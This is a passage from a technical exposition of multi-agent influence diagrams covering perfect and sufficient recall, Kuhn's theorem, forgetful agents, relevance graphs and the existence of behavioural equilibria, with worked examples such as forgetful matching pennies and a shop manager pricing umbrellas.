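Hammond and colleagues use Kuhn's theorem to prove that every MAID in which all agents have perfect recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. Nash's theorem provides an equilibrium in mixed policies, and we then replace each agent's mixed policy with an equivalent behavioural one, one agent at a time. No replacement changes the probability of any course of play, so every agent's expected utility stays the same.

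No agent can gain by switching to another behavioural policy either. Agents with perfect recall are not absent-minded, and the mixed equilibrium excludes such gains for any agent that is not absent-minded.

For example, suppose Bob chooses heads or tails twice and remembers his first choice. Alice sees neither choice and bets on whether they match, and the loser pays the winner 1. In one mixed equilibrium, Bob draws "H, then H" or "T, then H" with equal probability, and Alice tosses a coin to choose her bet. Bob's equivalent behavioural policy is to toss a coin for his first choice, A, and always choose H for his second, B. His choices still match half the time, so Alice cannot gain by changing her bet, and Bob cannot gain against her coin toss.

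If only one agent in a game lacks perfect recall, we can still convert every other agent's mixed policy into an equivalent behavioural policy. In the resulting equilibrium, only that agent may need to choose a policy at random before play begins.

### Is perfect recall necessary?

For a graph, the answer depends on whether the equivalence must hold in every game with that graph or only in one game with particular probability tables.

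Suppose an agent lacks perfect recall, each variable has at least two possible values, and no two decisions share a rule. Then we can always choose tables for which some mixed policy has no behavioural equivalent, so the equivalence does not hold in every game. If the agent does not see one of its earlier actions, a mixed policy can randomise between "H both times" and "T both times", as in the example without the edge. We choose tables that give the agent no other clue about the earlier action, so no behavioural policy can reproduce this correlation.

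If the agent sees its earlier action but has lost an earlier observation, the shop manager shows what goes wrong. Let wet and dry days be equally likely. Before the day starts, the manager tosses a coin between two plans:

- put umbrellas in the window only if it is wet, and cut the price in the afternoon
- put umbrellas in the window only if it is dry, and keep the price

The price then falls exactly when the morning's choice suited the weather. To do this with a behavioural policy, a manager who sees umbrellas in the window would have to cut the price on wet days and keep it on dry days. But umbrellas are in the window on half of the wet days and half of the dry days, so the manager learns nothing about the weather from seeing them. The manager therefore cannot reproduce the mixed policy, despite remembering the morning's action.

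In a single game, however, an agent can fail the test on the graph even though every mixed policy has a behavioural equivalent. Suppose that a display X shows the agent's choice at A without error, and that the graph has edges A → X and X → B but no edge A → B. The agent fails the test because A is not a parent of B. But at B it can read its earlier choice from the display, so the formula for π gives a legal rule for every mixed policy.

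This depends on the table for X as well as on the graph. If the display is wrong one time in ten, an agent that mixes equally between "H both times" and "T both times" always makes matching choices, while a behavioural policy with the same coin toss at A can match them at most 90% of the time. A game tree without impossible branches has perfect recall if the display is perfect but not if it is noisy, although the graph lacks perfect recall in both cases. Koller and Milch's conversion keeps branches of probability zero, so a modeller would have to remove them to see this difference.

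An agent that uses a pure policy doesn't need to see its own past actions, because it can deduce them from its policy and what it observed, as long as it still remembers those observations. If its policy is "H, then H", it knows at B that it chose H at A, even without the edge A → B. For each pure policy that uses this edge, another produces the same play without it, such as "H, then H" in place of "H, then copy".

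This doesn't restore the equivalence, because an agent that tosses a coin at A and forgets the result knows from its policy only that the coin was fair. Kaneko and Kline (1995), in *Behavior Strategies, Mixed Strategies and Perfect Recall*, find that mixed strategies make up for lost memory completely if and only if the game meets a condition they call A-loss, which roughly means that everything the player forgets can be traced back to forgetting its own actions. Behaviour strategies never make up for it completely. The agent without the edge A → B meets the condition. The shop manager does not, because no list of actions whose afternoon action ignores the weather can produce "always put umbrellas in the window, and cut the price only if it is wet".

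Perfect recall is also not necessary for a behavioural equilibrium to exist, and many games with forgetful agents have one. Hammond and colleagues give a MAID with imperfect recall in which one mixed policy profile has no behavioural equivalent, but a behavioural equilibrium still exists because the agents have sufficient recall, a weaker condition that depends on the relevance graph. Foo and Schipper describe perfect recall as necessary, citing a 2008 example by Wichardt of a game without a behavioural equilibrium. That example shows that existence is not guaranteed for all games once perfect recall is dropped.

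The necessity half of Kuhn's theorem also assumes that players know which moves exist. Foo and Schipper show that if players can discover new moves during play, perfect recall still guarantees that every mixed strategy has a behavioural equivalent, provided that players do not form false beliefs about how they reached their current position. But in these games every mixed strategy may have an equivalent even when a player lacks perfect recall. To restore the necessity half, Foo and Schipper have to assume that a player's awareness never changes along a path of play.

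### The price of remembering everything

Perfect recall makes decision tables grow quickly. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions with two actions each, and gets one new two-valued observation before each decision. At decision k it sees k observations and its k − 1 earlier actions, so the decision has 2k − 1 parents and 2^(2k−1) contexts. The number of contexts quadruples with each decision, from 2 at the first to 2¹⁹ = 524,288 at the tenth.

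| What the agent sees at each decision | Contexts at the tenth decision | Contexts at all ten |
|---|---|---|
| All observations and all its own earlier actions | 524,288 | 699,050 |
| All observations, none of its earlier actions | 1,024 | 2,046 |
| The new observation, the previous one and its previous action | 8 | 74 |
| The new observation only | 2 | 20 |

With two actions, a behavioural policy needs one probability per context, so the last column also gives the number of parameters in the policy. The graph stays small, with 100 information edges under perfect recall and 10 if the agent sees only the new observation at each decision.

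Under any one pure policy, the agent's observations determine its earlier actions, so most of the 699,050 contexts never occur. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the agent can therefore play optimally with the 2,046 contexts in the second row, which leave out its own actions. In equilibrium it may need the full table, because it may have to randomise and then condition its later actions on the ones it chose.

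Even the full table is far smaller than a mixed policy. Under perfect recall, the agent has 2^699,050 pure policies, a number with more than 210,000 digits, and a mixed policy assigns a weight to each. By Kuhn's theorem, the agent can use 699,050 probabilities instead and still produce any distribution over outcomes that a mixed policy can.

That is still too many for the usual methods of working with MAIDs. Fox and colleagues note that analysts normally assume each node has few parents compared with the number of variables in the graph, which keeps the tables manageable. Perfect recall breaks this assumption in any long game. In the example, the tenth decision has 19 parents, which are all the other chance and decision variables in the graph. Its table has half as many rows as the full game tree has endpoints, so the MAID loses much of its advantage over the tree for this agent.

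## Forgetting what one saw or did

The agent with ten decisions could keep its tables small by dropping some information edges, but it would then lose perfect recall. Fox and colleagues call an agent *forgetful* if one of its decisions has no edge from an earlier decision, or from one of that earlier decision's parents, and the two decisions have separate decision rules. The mechanised graph then has a decision-rule node for each of the two.

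A forgetful agent has forgotten only the value of something it once saw or did. Unlike an absent-minded agent, it always knows which decision it is facing.

### Losing an action and losing an observation

The shop manager's problem shows how these two kinds of loss differ. Suppose wet and dry days are equally likely. Umbrellas in the window bring in 4 whatever the weather. The afternoon brings in 10 if the manager keeps the price on a wet day or cuts it on a dry one, and nothing otherwise. The MAID has a chance node W for the weather, a window decision D₁, a price decision D₂ and a utility node with edges from all three. The manager always sees the weather in the morning, so the edge W → D₁ stays. We can then vary the edges into D₂:

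| Edges into the price decision | What the manager has forgotten | Best policy | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| From W and D₁ | Nothing | Always fill the window, and set the price by the weather | 14 |
| From W only | The morning's action | The same | 14 |
| From D₁ only | The weather | Fill the window only on wet days, and cut the price if it is empty | 12 |
| None | Both | Always fill the window, and charge the same price every day | 9 |

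Forgetting the action doesn't lower the manager's payoff here, because a manager with a pure policy can deduce it. Forgetting the weather lowers the payoff by 2. The manager can't deduce from their policy whether it rained, so they use the window to record the weather, which means leaving it empty half the time.

An agent that forgets only its own actions has what Kaneko and Kline call *A-loss recall*, and it is worse off only when it needs to be unpredictable. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives the exact definition: for any two nodes in one of a player's information sets, either the player took the same actions on the way to both, or both paths pass through an earlier information set where the player chose differently. The manager in the second row meets this condition. On a wet afternoon they cannot tell whether the window is full or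 empty, but the two possibilities result from different choices on the same wet morning.

The manager in the third row fails this condition because a full window could follow a wet morning or a dry one, and the manager could tell those mornings apart at the time. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, call this *signal loss*. For the corresponding tree to have A-loss recall, it is sufficient that the only edges an agent lacks for perfect recall in the graph are edges from its own decisions.

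Whether the manager in the last row has lost both depends on how we draw the tree. The price decision has no parents, so a tree can put it first. In that tree, the manager sets the price, sees the weather and then arranges the window without remembering the price, so the game has A-loss recall. The reordering doesn't change the payoffs or the available policies. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) use this kind of reordering to simplify games, and prove that any game without absent-minded players has an equivalent game with A-loss recall, though its tree may be exponentially larger.

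### Matching pennies with a forgotten move

In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if the choices match, and Bob wins 1 from Alice if they differ. In Fox and colleagues' version, Bob must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, by which time he has forgotten it. If his two moves differ, he forfeits and Alice wins.

The MAID has Bob's decisions B₁ and B₂, Alice's decision A, and a utility node for each player. All three decisions have edges to both utility nodes, and there are no information edges. Bob's payoffs are below, and Alice's are their negatives.

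| Alice | Bob: heads, heads | Bob: heads, tails | Bob: tails, heads | Bob: tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Tails | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Let a be the probability that Alice chooses heads, and let p and q be the probabilities that Bob chooses heads at B₁ and at B₂. Bob wins if he chooses heads twice and Alice chooses tails, or the other way round, so his expected utility under a behavioural policy is

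EU = 2 × [pq(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − q)a] − 1

Bob can use a mixed policy by tossing one coin before play to choose between "heads, heads" and "tails, tails". His two moves then always match, and he beats Alice half the time whatever she does, which guarantees him an expected payoff of 0.

**Bob with a behavioural policy.** Alice can choose heads if pq is larger than (1 − p)(1 − q) and tails if it is smaller, so that Bob wins only with the probability of the smaller product. The two products multiply to p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16 because p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are each at most 1/4. The smaller product is therefore at most 1/4, so the most Bob can guarantee is 2 × 1/4 − 1 = −1/2, which he gets by tossing a fair coin at each decision.

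If Alice tosses a fair coin, Bob wins half the time when his moves agree and never when they disagree, so he gets at most 0. She cannot keep him below 0, because "tails, tails" gives him more than 0 if she is more likely to play heads, and "heads, heads" does if she is more likely to play tails.

These figures rule out an equilibrium in behavioural policies. In an equilibrium Bob would get at least 0, because one of his two matching pairs earns at least 0 whatever policy Alice uses. Alice would get at least 1/2, because she can hold Bob to −1/2 or less whatever behavioural policy he uses. Both can't be true, because their payoffs always add up to 0.

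The same test works for every two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that such a game has a behavioural equilibrium exactly when the most one player can guarantee itself equals the least the other can hold it to. They also show that if neither player can gain more than ε by switching policies, the gap between these two values is at most 2ε. The gap in Bob's game is 1/2, so under any pair of behavioural policies at least one player can gain 1/4 or more by switching, which rules out even a close approximation to an equilibrium.

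Adding the edge B₁ → B₂ lets Bob see his first decision when he makes his second, and this restores a Nash equilibrium. Bob tosses a coin to choose the move he submits and then confirms that move, while Alice tosses her own coin. Both have an expected payoff of 0, and neither can gain by changing strategy.

### Averaging two best replies

As described earlier, this happens because the average of two best replies need not be a best reply. When Alice tosses a fair coin, Bob gets 0 from either matching pair, p = q = 1 or p = q = 0, but −1/2 from their average, p = q = 1/2.

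If Bob uses the same probability t at both decisions, his payoff against Alice's coin is −2t(1 − t). It falls from 0 at t = 0 to −3/8 at t = 1/4 and −1/2 at t = 1/2, then rises back to 0 at t = 1. The payoff is curved because his expected utility contains the products pq and (1 − p)(1 − q). If Bob changes only p or only q, his payoff is linear, so the average of two best choices of p is as good as either. Averaging two best choices can lower his payoff only if they differ in both p and q.

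As a result, the players may never reach a stable pair of policies. If Bob tosses a coin for each of his two choices, Alice can do no better than toss her own, but Bob would then rather play "heads, heads". Alice responds by switching to heads, Bob to "tails, tails", Alice to tails, and so on. Bob can't use a behavioural policy to randomise between his two matching pairs without sometimes forfeiting.

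### Earlier counterexamples, and games that keep an equilibrium

Game theorists already knew of this problem in game trees. The standard reference is Wichardt (2008), *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, which gives a game with no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, point out that Başar and Olsder had noted informally in 1999 that this could happen.

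In Wichardt's game, as in Bob's, one player moves twice without remembering the first move, and an opponent moves once. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten the first choice, and can score only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. A goal is worth 3 to the shooter, and any other outcome is worth −1. These are Bob's payoffs doubled and raised by 1, so the best replies are the same in both games. The shooter can guarantee an expected payoff of 0, and the goalkeeper can hold it to at most 1.

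Čermák and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for a two-player game with A-loss recall to have a behavioural equilibrium. The condition is that the same game with the forgetful player's memory restored has an equilibrium in which that player acts the same way in any situations it could not tell apart without the memory.

If Bob remembers his first choice, equilibrium requires him to toss a fair coin for B₁ and then copy the result. He can't copy a result he has forgotten, so the forgetful game has no equilibrium. In the earlier game where Alice bets on whether Bob's two choices match, one equilibrium has Bob toss a coin for the first choice and always choose heads for the second. His second choice doesn't depend on the first, so this is still an equilibrium when he forgets it.

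Only half of the result holds for games where a player forgets an observation. An equilibrium of this kind in the game with memory is still an equilibrium in the game without it, but the game without memory can also have equilibria that don't correspond to any in the game with memory. For example, the manager who forgets the weather has an optimal policy worth 12, which is an equilibrium because there is only one agent. A manager who remembered the weather would switch to the policy worth 14, which sets different prices on wet and dry days.

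### A team that cannot talk

Suppose Bob submits the move and a partner, Carol, confirms it. They win or lose together, but he cannot tell her what he submitted. The graph is the same as before, except that B₂ belongs to Carol and she has a copy of Bob's utility node. The missing edge now represents a lack of communication.

Lambert and colleagues credit Isbell (1957) with the idea that a forgetful player can stand for an organisation whose members have the same preferences but cannot coordinate their actions. Gimbert and colleagues treat two partners in the card game bridge as a single player with imperfect recall, who knows one partner's cards when bidding for that partner and has forgotten them when bidding for the other. The second partner hears the first one's bid but does not see the cards behind it, like the shop manager on an afternoon when only the window is visible.

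Splitting Bob into two people changes the equilibria, however. Forgetful Bob can revise his policy for both decisions at once, while Bob and Carol can each change only their own. Their game has three equilibria:

- All three players toss fair coins. The team gets −1/2. Given the other two coins, no one's choice affects their own expected payoff.
- Bob, Carol and Alice all choose heads. The team gets −1. If Bob or Carol alone switched to tails, the team would forfeit and still get −1.
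- All three choose tails, with the same result.

None of these is an equilibrium for forgetful Bob, who would gain by changing both moves together.

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, study teams of this kind against a single adversary. As Iimura (2024) restates the theory in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, the members choose independent policies that give the team the highest payoff it can guarantee. Such policies always exist, they always form part of an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays the team more. For Bob and Carol this is the equilibrium with three coin tosses.

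The theory assumes that the members can communicate before play but not during it, and Iimura concludes that they cannot correlate their choices. That conclusion needs a further assumption, because if Bob and Carol can meet beforehand, they could toss one coin together, agree to play "heads, heads" or "tails, tails" accordingly, and guarantee themselves 0. The lecture notes for *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) separate the cases more carefully, using the team-maxmin solution only for teams that never communicate and treating teams that are silent only during play as able to correlate. A team's guarantee can fall short of the value to which the adversary can hold it only if the team never communicates. In Bob and Carol's game, private messages during play would not improve on a shared coin, since 0 is already the most they can guarantee.

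### Can a forgetful agent keep a random draw?

Two people can easily agree on the result of a coin toss before they part, but it is harder to see how one person could remember the toss and forget a move made afterwards. Tewolde and colleagues leave mixed strategies out of their analysis because coordinating one's actions through a shared random draw is itself a form of memory.

The objection is right about Bob's game. If he remembers on the day that the coin selected "heads, heads", he knows that he submitted heads. If he could write the draw on a card, he could also write his move on it. Letting him use the mixed policy therefore has the same effect as putting the edge B₁ → B₂ back.

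It is less accurate when the agent has forgotten an observation. A random draw made before the day starts cannot carry information about the weather, so the shop manager can earn no more than 12 even with the chosen plan pinned to the wall.

A second difficulty for the objection is that every policy, even a behavioural one, requires some memory. Bob has to know his rule for B₂ when he makes that decision. If his rule for B₁ is pure, he could also work out from it what he submitted, since no draw is involved. The dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* separates two kinds of information that a strategy can contain beyond what the player sees, and finds that behaviour strategies contain only one while mixed strategies contain both.

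The proof that Bob's game has no equilibrium relies on this ability to remember a plan. Bob upsets any proposed equilibrium by switching to a matching pair, which works only if he remembers the new plan when he acts. A modeller who assumes he can't remember even his plan should treat his two decisions as belonging to separate people, like Bob and Carol, and the game then has equilibria.

Lambert and colleagues take roughly this view. They argue that a player with imperfect recall can control only its current action, and they define equilibria on that basis. These equilibria always exist, but some look foolish. In one, Alice always chooses heads and Bob loses every time by choosing heads twice, since he can't do better by changing only one of his two choices. They accept that some players can plan ahead, and for those players they suggest mixed strategies with the usual definition of equilibrium.

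We can also keep the mixed equilibrium without requiring Bob to remember a draw. Suppose Alice meets a Bob from a large population, half of whom always play heads out of habit and half of whom always play tails. Alice cannot tell which kind she has met, so she can do no better than toss a coin. Against her coin, neither kind of Bob gains by changing his habit. The probabilities in the mixed policy then describe Alice's uncertainty about Bob. This works for a single meeting, but if Alice played the same Bob repeatedly, she would learn his habit and then win every time.

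## Sufficient recall and the relevance graph

Bob's forgetful matching-pennies game has no equilibrium in behavioural policies, but many other games with forgetful agents do. Bob's best rule for the first move depends on his rule for the second, and vice versa. If no agent has a circular dependence like this among its own decision rules, a behavioural equilibrium exists. A modeller can check for circular dependences from the graph alone, without probabilities or payoffs, using a standard test for independence in Bayesian networks.

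### d-separation

The test, *d-separation*, works on paths, which are chains of neighbouring nodes joined by edges pointing in either direction. A path can pass through a node in three ways.

- **Chain**, T → S → O. In the job-market game, the firm's offer carries information about temperament, but not to someone who already knows whether the worker studied. Knowing S closes the path.
- **Fork**, S ← T → R. Education and the letter of reference go together because temperament influences both. Knowing T closes the path.
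- **Collider**, A → M ← B. Suppose A and B are separate coin tosses and a bell, M, rings if they match. One coin tells us nothing about the other until we know whether the bell rang, and then it tells us everything. Knowing M opens the path, and so does knowing anything that M influences, such as a neighbour's report of the bell.

A set of known variables *blocks* a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle node is known, or a collider where neither the middle node nor any of its descendants is known. Two variables are d-separated given the known variables if the known variables block every path between them. They are then independent given the known variables for any choice of probability tables. If any path is open, some choice of tables makes them dependent, though other choices may not.

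The shop manager sees the weather W, arranges the window D₁, and later sets a price D₂ after seeing only the window. The takings U depend on all three. Given D₁, the weather is independent of the price because every path between them is blocked. The path W → D₁ → D₂ is a chain through a known node, and the paths W → U ← D₂ and W → U ← D₁ → D₂ both have an unobserved collider at U. If the day's takings are also known, the collider is open and the weather and price are no longer independent, since low takings after a price cut suggest rain.

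### When one decision rule matters to another

Now hold every decision rule fixed except the one at a decision D. The owner's expected utility is

EU = K + Σ Pr(c) × π(d | c) × Q(d, c), summed over all contexts c and actions d

Here Q(d, c) is the expected total of the owner's utility nodes downstream of D, given that the agent sees c and does d. K is the utility that D cannot affect. A rule is best if, in every context that can occur, it uses only actions with the highest Q. The rule at another decision can therefore change which actions are best in a context only by changing Q.

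The remaining case is contexts that never occur. In Bagwell's game, suppose the follower sees the leader's action and the leader always chooses S. The follower's rule "S after either action" is then a best response, since the follower never sees C. If the leader switches to always choosing C, the follower earns 3 with this rule but would earn 4 with "S after S, C after C". So whether the first rule is best depends on the leader's rule. But the follower doesn't need to know the leader's rule, because the second rule is best whatever the leader does.

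The definition of *strategic relevance* accounts for this. Rule A is relevant to rule B if changing only A can make an optimal B suboptimal, and B cannot be made optimal again by changing it only in contexts that never occurred before A changed. In the example, changing the follower's response to C is such a change, and it makes the follower's rule optimal again, so the leader's rule is not relevant to it.

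Koller and Milch's 2001 definition lacks the clause. Read literally, it makes the leader's rule relevant here, which contradicts their own account of games in which agents see every move. Hammond and colleagues and Fox and colleagues include a clause, but it refers to the contexts that occur under the *second* profile. With that wording the clause excludes nothing, because two rules that agree in every context that occurs under the second profile have the same expected utility under it. The clause has to refer to the first profile instead.

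Hammond and colleagues also define a broader kind of relevance, for agents who merely play best responses. This definition has no such clause, so anything that affects which contexts occur can be relevant. The leader's rule is relevant to the follower's in this broader sense. The relevance graph below uses the narrower sense.

The graphical test for strategic relevance is called *s-reachability*. To find out whether the rule at D′ is relevant to the rule at D:

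1. Add the decision-rule node Π_D′ as a parent of D′.
2. Treat D and all of its parents as known.
3. Look for an open path from Π_D′ to any of the owner's utility nodes downstream of D.

If there is no open path, the rule at D′ is not relevant. If there is one, the rule is relevant in some game with this graph. Koller and Milch prove both claims and point out that an open path does not make the rule relevant in every such game, since particular payoffs can cancel the influence. Testing all pairs of decisions takes time that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

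### Two decisions and one payoff

The *relevance graph* has a node for every decision rule and an arrow from Π_A to Π_B if the rule at A is relevant to the rule at B. (Koller and Milch's 2001 paper draws the arrows the other way round.)

Suppose one agent chooses heads or tails at A and again at B. It gets 2 for choosing tails both times, 1 for choosing heads both times and 0 otherwise. A and B each have an edge to the utility node U, and there is no edge between A and B.

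To test whether Π_A is relevant to Π_B, we treat B, which has no parents, as known. The chain Π_A → A → U is open because the agent doesn't know A at B, so we draw the edge Π_A → Π_B. The same reasoning with the names swapped gives Π_B → Π_A, so the graph has a cycle. For example, if the agent chooses heads at A with probability p, then heads at B is worth p and tails is worth 2(1 − p), so the best choice at B changes when p passes 2/3.

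Adding the information edge A → B removes the arrow Π_A → Π_B. When we test Π_A against Π_B, the known nodes are now A and B, so the path Π_A → A → U is blocked at A. The best rule at B is to copy A, however the agent chose at A. The arrow Π_B → Π_A stays because the agent doesn't know B when it chooses A, which leaves the path Π_B → B → U open. The agent should choose tails at A if the rule at B is to copy, and heads if the rule at B is always heads.

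With a single arrow, we can settle B's rule first and then A's. A cycle allows no such order, and improving one rule at a time can miss a better strategy. For example, if an agent lacks the information edge and currently plays heads twice, it loses by changing either choice alone but would gain by changing both.

The test gives the following results for two-agent games, where L is the first agent's decision and F is the second's. Rows four to six are Koller and Milch's examples.

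| Game | What the second agent sees | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Bagwell's game with the edge | The leader's action | Π_F → Π_L |
| Bagwell's game without the edge | Nothing | Both |
| Bagwell's game with errors | A signal of the action | Both |
| Card game | The bet but not the card | Both |
| First agent affects the second only through a chance variable | That variable | Π_F → Π_L |
| First agent doesn't care what the second does | Nothing | Π_L → Π_F |

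The card game has the arrow Π_L → Π_F because the bet is an observed collider between Π_L and the card, and the card affects the payoff. The job-market game has both arrows for the same reason, with education as the collider.

### The condition on one agent

An agent has *sufficient recall* if the relevance graph, restricted to that agent's own decision rules, has no cycle. An agent with only one decision always has sufficient recall. Forgetful Bob lacks it because the graph has arrows in both directions between his two decision rules.

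Fox and colleagues note that the definition assumes each decision has its own rule, so it is meant for agents that may forget but are not absent-minded.

Perfect recall implies sufficient recall. Under perfect recall, an agent choosing at D₂ knows its earlier decision D₁ and all of D₁'s parents. Any path from Π₁, the rule at D₁, must first enter D₁. If the path leaves along an edge out of D₁, it is a chain through a known node and is blocked. If it continues to a parent of D₁, the collider at D₁ is open, but the path is blocked at the parent, which is also known. An earlier rule is therefore never relevant to a later one, so every arrow among the agent's own rules runs from later to earlier and no cycle can form.

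Sufficient recall does not imply perfect recall. Suppose Bob plays ordinary matching pennies against Alice in the morning and against Carol in the afternoon, and by the afternoon has forgotten the morning. Each game has its own utility nodes. When we test whether his morning rule is relevant to his afternoon rule, only the afternoon payoff counts, and no path leads to it from the morning. The relevance graph has no arrows between his two rules, so he has sufficient recall.

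He can still toss one coin in advance to decide whether to play heads twice or tails twice, and no behavioural policy can produce this correlation. But the correlation doesn't affect anyone's payoff, and the players are in a behavioural equilibrium if each of them tosses a separate coin in each game.

The result depends on how the modeller draws Bob's payoff. If one utility node represents his total winnings over the day, both decisions lead into it and the test finds a cycle, although the game is the same. A utility that is a sum of separate parts is therefore better drawn as separate nodes.

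Hammond and colleagues give an example with a single agent. It has the shape of the shop manager's problem: the agent sees a fair chance variable at its first decision, and only its own first action at the second. Told with umbrellas, their mixed policy picks one of two plans with equal probability:

- put umbrellas in the window only if it is wet, then cut the price if they are in the window and keep it otherwise
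- always put umbrellas in the window, and never cut the price

On a wet day the window is full and the price falls half the time. On a dry day with a full window, it never falls. A behavioural manager who sees a full window can't treat the two cases differently, so no behavioural policy matches the plan. The closest one fills the window on every wet day and half of dry ones, then cuts the price one time in three when the window is full:

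| Weather | Window | Price | Mixed policy | Behavioural policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | Full | Cut | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Wet | Full | Kept | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Dry | Full | Cut | 0 | 1/12 |
| Dry | Full | Kept | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Dry | Empty | Kept | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The two columns differ, but each window goes with each kind of weather equally often in both, and so does each price with each window. If the morning's takings depend on weather and window, and the afternoon's on window and price, both policies earn the same. The manager also has sufficient recall in this case, because the weather affects the afternoon's takings only through the window. In the earlier version, where the right price depended on the weather, the path from the window rule through the known window back to the weather and on to the takings is open, and the manager's relevance graph has a cycle.

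A lone agent that is not absent-minded always has an optimal pure policy, with or without sufficient recall, so this example must have an equilibrium. Sufficient recall is therefore not necessary for an equilibrium, and the graph alone can guarantee one without it. Bob's day with Alice and Carol better illustrates why the condition matters.

### Solving a game in pieces

The relevance graph also shows how to break a game up. A *component* is a largest possible set of decision rules in which arrows lead from every rule to every other. A rule that is in no cycle is a component by itself. Koller and Milch's procedure goes as follows:

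1. Give every decision a rule that uses every action with positive probability.
2. Choose a component that has no arrows coming in from unsolved components.
3. Keep all other rules fixed, find an equilibrium among the decisions in the component, and put those rules in place.
4. Repeat until every component is solved.

The rules that are still arbitrary in step 3 are irrelevant to the component, so its solution still holds when they change later. They must give every action positive probability so that the component's agents choose sensibly in every context those rules could lead to.

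In the *Tree Killer* example, every component is a single decision. The first is Bob's rule for calling the tree doctor, followed by Alice's rule for building the patio and then her rule for poisoning the tree. In the road example, each component contains the decisions for two plots that face each other. With only four plots, the game tree has 6,561 endpoints and a table of pure policy profiles has 3⁶⁰ cells, about 4 × 10²⁸. (Koller and Milch print a figure nine times smaller, but their formula gives 3⁶⁰.) The procedure instead solves two games with two decisions each, once for every situation the owners might see.

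The parts of a game that can be solved separately often don't appear as subgames in the game tree. Suppose the firm in the job-market game cares only about whether a worker studied, not about temperament. The worker's decision rule is then no longer relevant to the firm's, so the firm's decision can be solved on its own. But the firm still can't tell a hard-working graduate from a lazy one, so the game tree has no proper subgames.

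Hammond and colleagues compared the time taken to solve the game tree and the MAID for a family of games in which one agent wins if everybody chooses heads, and the others play matching pennies in pairs. Each pair is a component in the MAID, while the tree has no separate parts. With nine agents, solving the MAID was about a thousand times faster.

Lauritzen and Nilsson had worked out the single-agent version in 2001. They called a limited memory influence diagram *soluble* if optimising its decisions one at a time, in some order, reaches the overall optimum. With a single agent, a diagram is soluble exactly when its relevance graph has no cycles. Koller and Milch remark that this line of work mentioned games with several agents but applied the method only to single-agent problems.

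### The existence theorem and a gap in its proof

Every MAID in which all agents have sufficient recall has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. Hammond and colleagues credit the result to Koller and Milch, who prove it only for perfect recall. In Proposition 8, Hammond and colleagues make the stronger claim that such a MAID has a subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies.

Their proof works through the parts of the game from smallest to largest, and they state that each stage adds at most one new decision per agent. If that were true, no agent would have to coordinate two decisions within a stage, and Nash's theorem would directly give an equilibrium there.

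The step is wrong, and the earlier game is a counterexample. Bob chooses heads or tails twice, remembering his first choice, and Alice bets on whether the choices match without seeing either. Bob has perfect recall, and the only arrow between his own rules runs from the second to the first. But Alice's payoff depends on both of his choices, so each of his rules is relevant to hers, and hers to each of his. This gives a cycle from Bob's first rule to Alice's, to Bob's second and back to his first. All three decisions are therefore in one component, and the first stage contains two of Bob's decisions. Any agent who acts unseen can link another agent's decisions in this way.

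Kuhn's theorem applies to Bob because he has perfect recall. We need a different argument for an agent with only sufficient recall, because decision rules that are each optimal individually may not be optimal together.

The difference matters in the following game. An agent first chooses to stop or go. If it goes, it then chooses left or right, knowing that it went. A rival who sees nothing bets on whether the agent stopped, and wins if the bet is correct.

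| Agent's play | Rival bets "stopped" | Rival bets "went" |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 |
| Go, then left | 3 | 2 |
| Go, then right | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent stops, its rule is to choose "right" if it goes, and the rival bets "stopped". Stopping is best given that the agent would choose "right" after going. Changing only the rule for the second decision gains nothing, because that decision never arises. Yet the agent would gain 2 by changing both rules at once.

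This example contradicts two published statements. Koller and Milch (2001) give a lemma that a lone agent with perfect recall plays optimally if each of its rules is optimal given the others. The agent here is a counterexample when the rival's bet is fixed. Hammond and colleagues claim in Proposition 9 that, under sufficient recall, the subgame perfect equilibria are exactly the profiles in which each rule is individually optimal in every subgame containing its decision. Here all three decisions are in one component, so the only such subgame is the whole game. The profile meets Proposition 9's condition but is not an equilibrium.

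The theorem itself still holds. The repair is to allow only rules that give every action at least some small probability ε > 0 in every context, so that every decision gets used.

Suppose each decision belongs to a different player, who has the real owner's payoff. Each rule governs one decision, so expected utility is linear in any single rule with the others fixed, and a mixture of two best rules is also best. The fixed-point argument behind Nash's theorem then gives a profile in which every rule is a best allowed response to all the others.

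Now suppose each agent again controls all its own decisions, and one agent considers another allowed policy that changes several of its rules. Because the agent has sufficient recall, we can list its decisions so that no rule is relevant to a decision further down the list. Let D be the last decision in the list where the two policies differ. The agent's other changes are all higher up, so they are irrelevant to D and leave Q unchanged there. Every allowed profile leads to the same set of possible contexts, so the old rule at D is still best in all of them. Switching D back to the old rule therefore doesn't lower the agent's payoff. Repeating this step up the list returns the agent to its old policy without lowering its payoff, so the new policy can't have been better.

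Repeating this as ε goes to 0 gives a sequence of profiles with a convergent subsequence. Expected utility is continuous in the policies, so if an agent could gain by deviating from the limit, it could also gain by an allowed deviation when ε is small enough. No allowed deviation gives a gain, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

In the example, the floor forces the agent to go at least occasionally, so its second rule must favour "left". Going is then better than stopping, and in the limit the agent goes and chooses left, and the rival bets "went".

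An equilibrium reached in this way is *trembling-hand perfect* in the sense of Hammond and colleagues, which means it is a limit of equilibria of games where agents make every possible mistake with small probability. The argument also works inside each subgame, because the floor makes the agents prepare for every subgame. So Proposition 8 is true, though the published proof does not establish it.

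### Observations an agent can ignore

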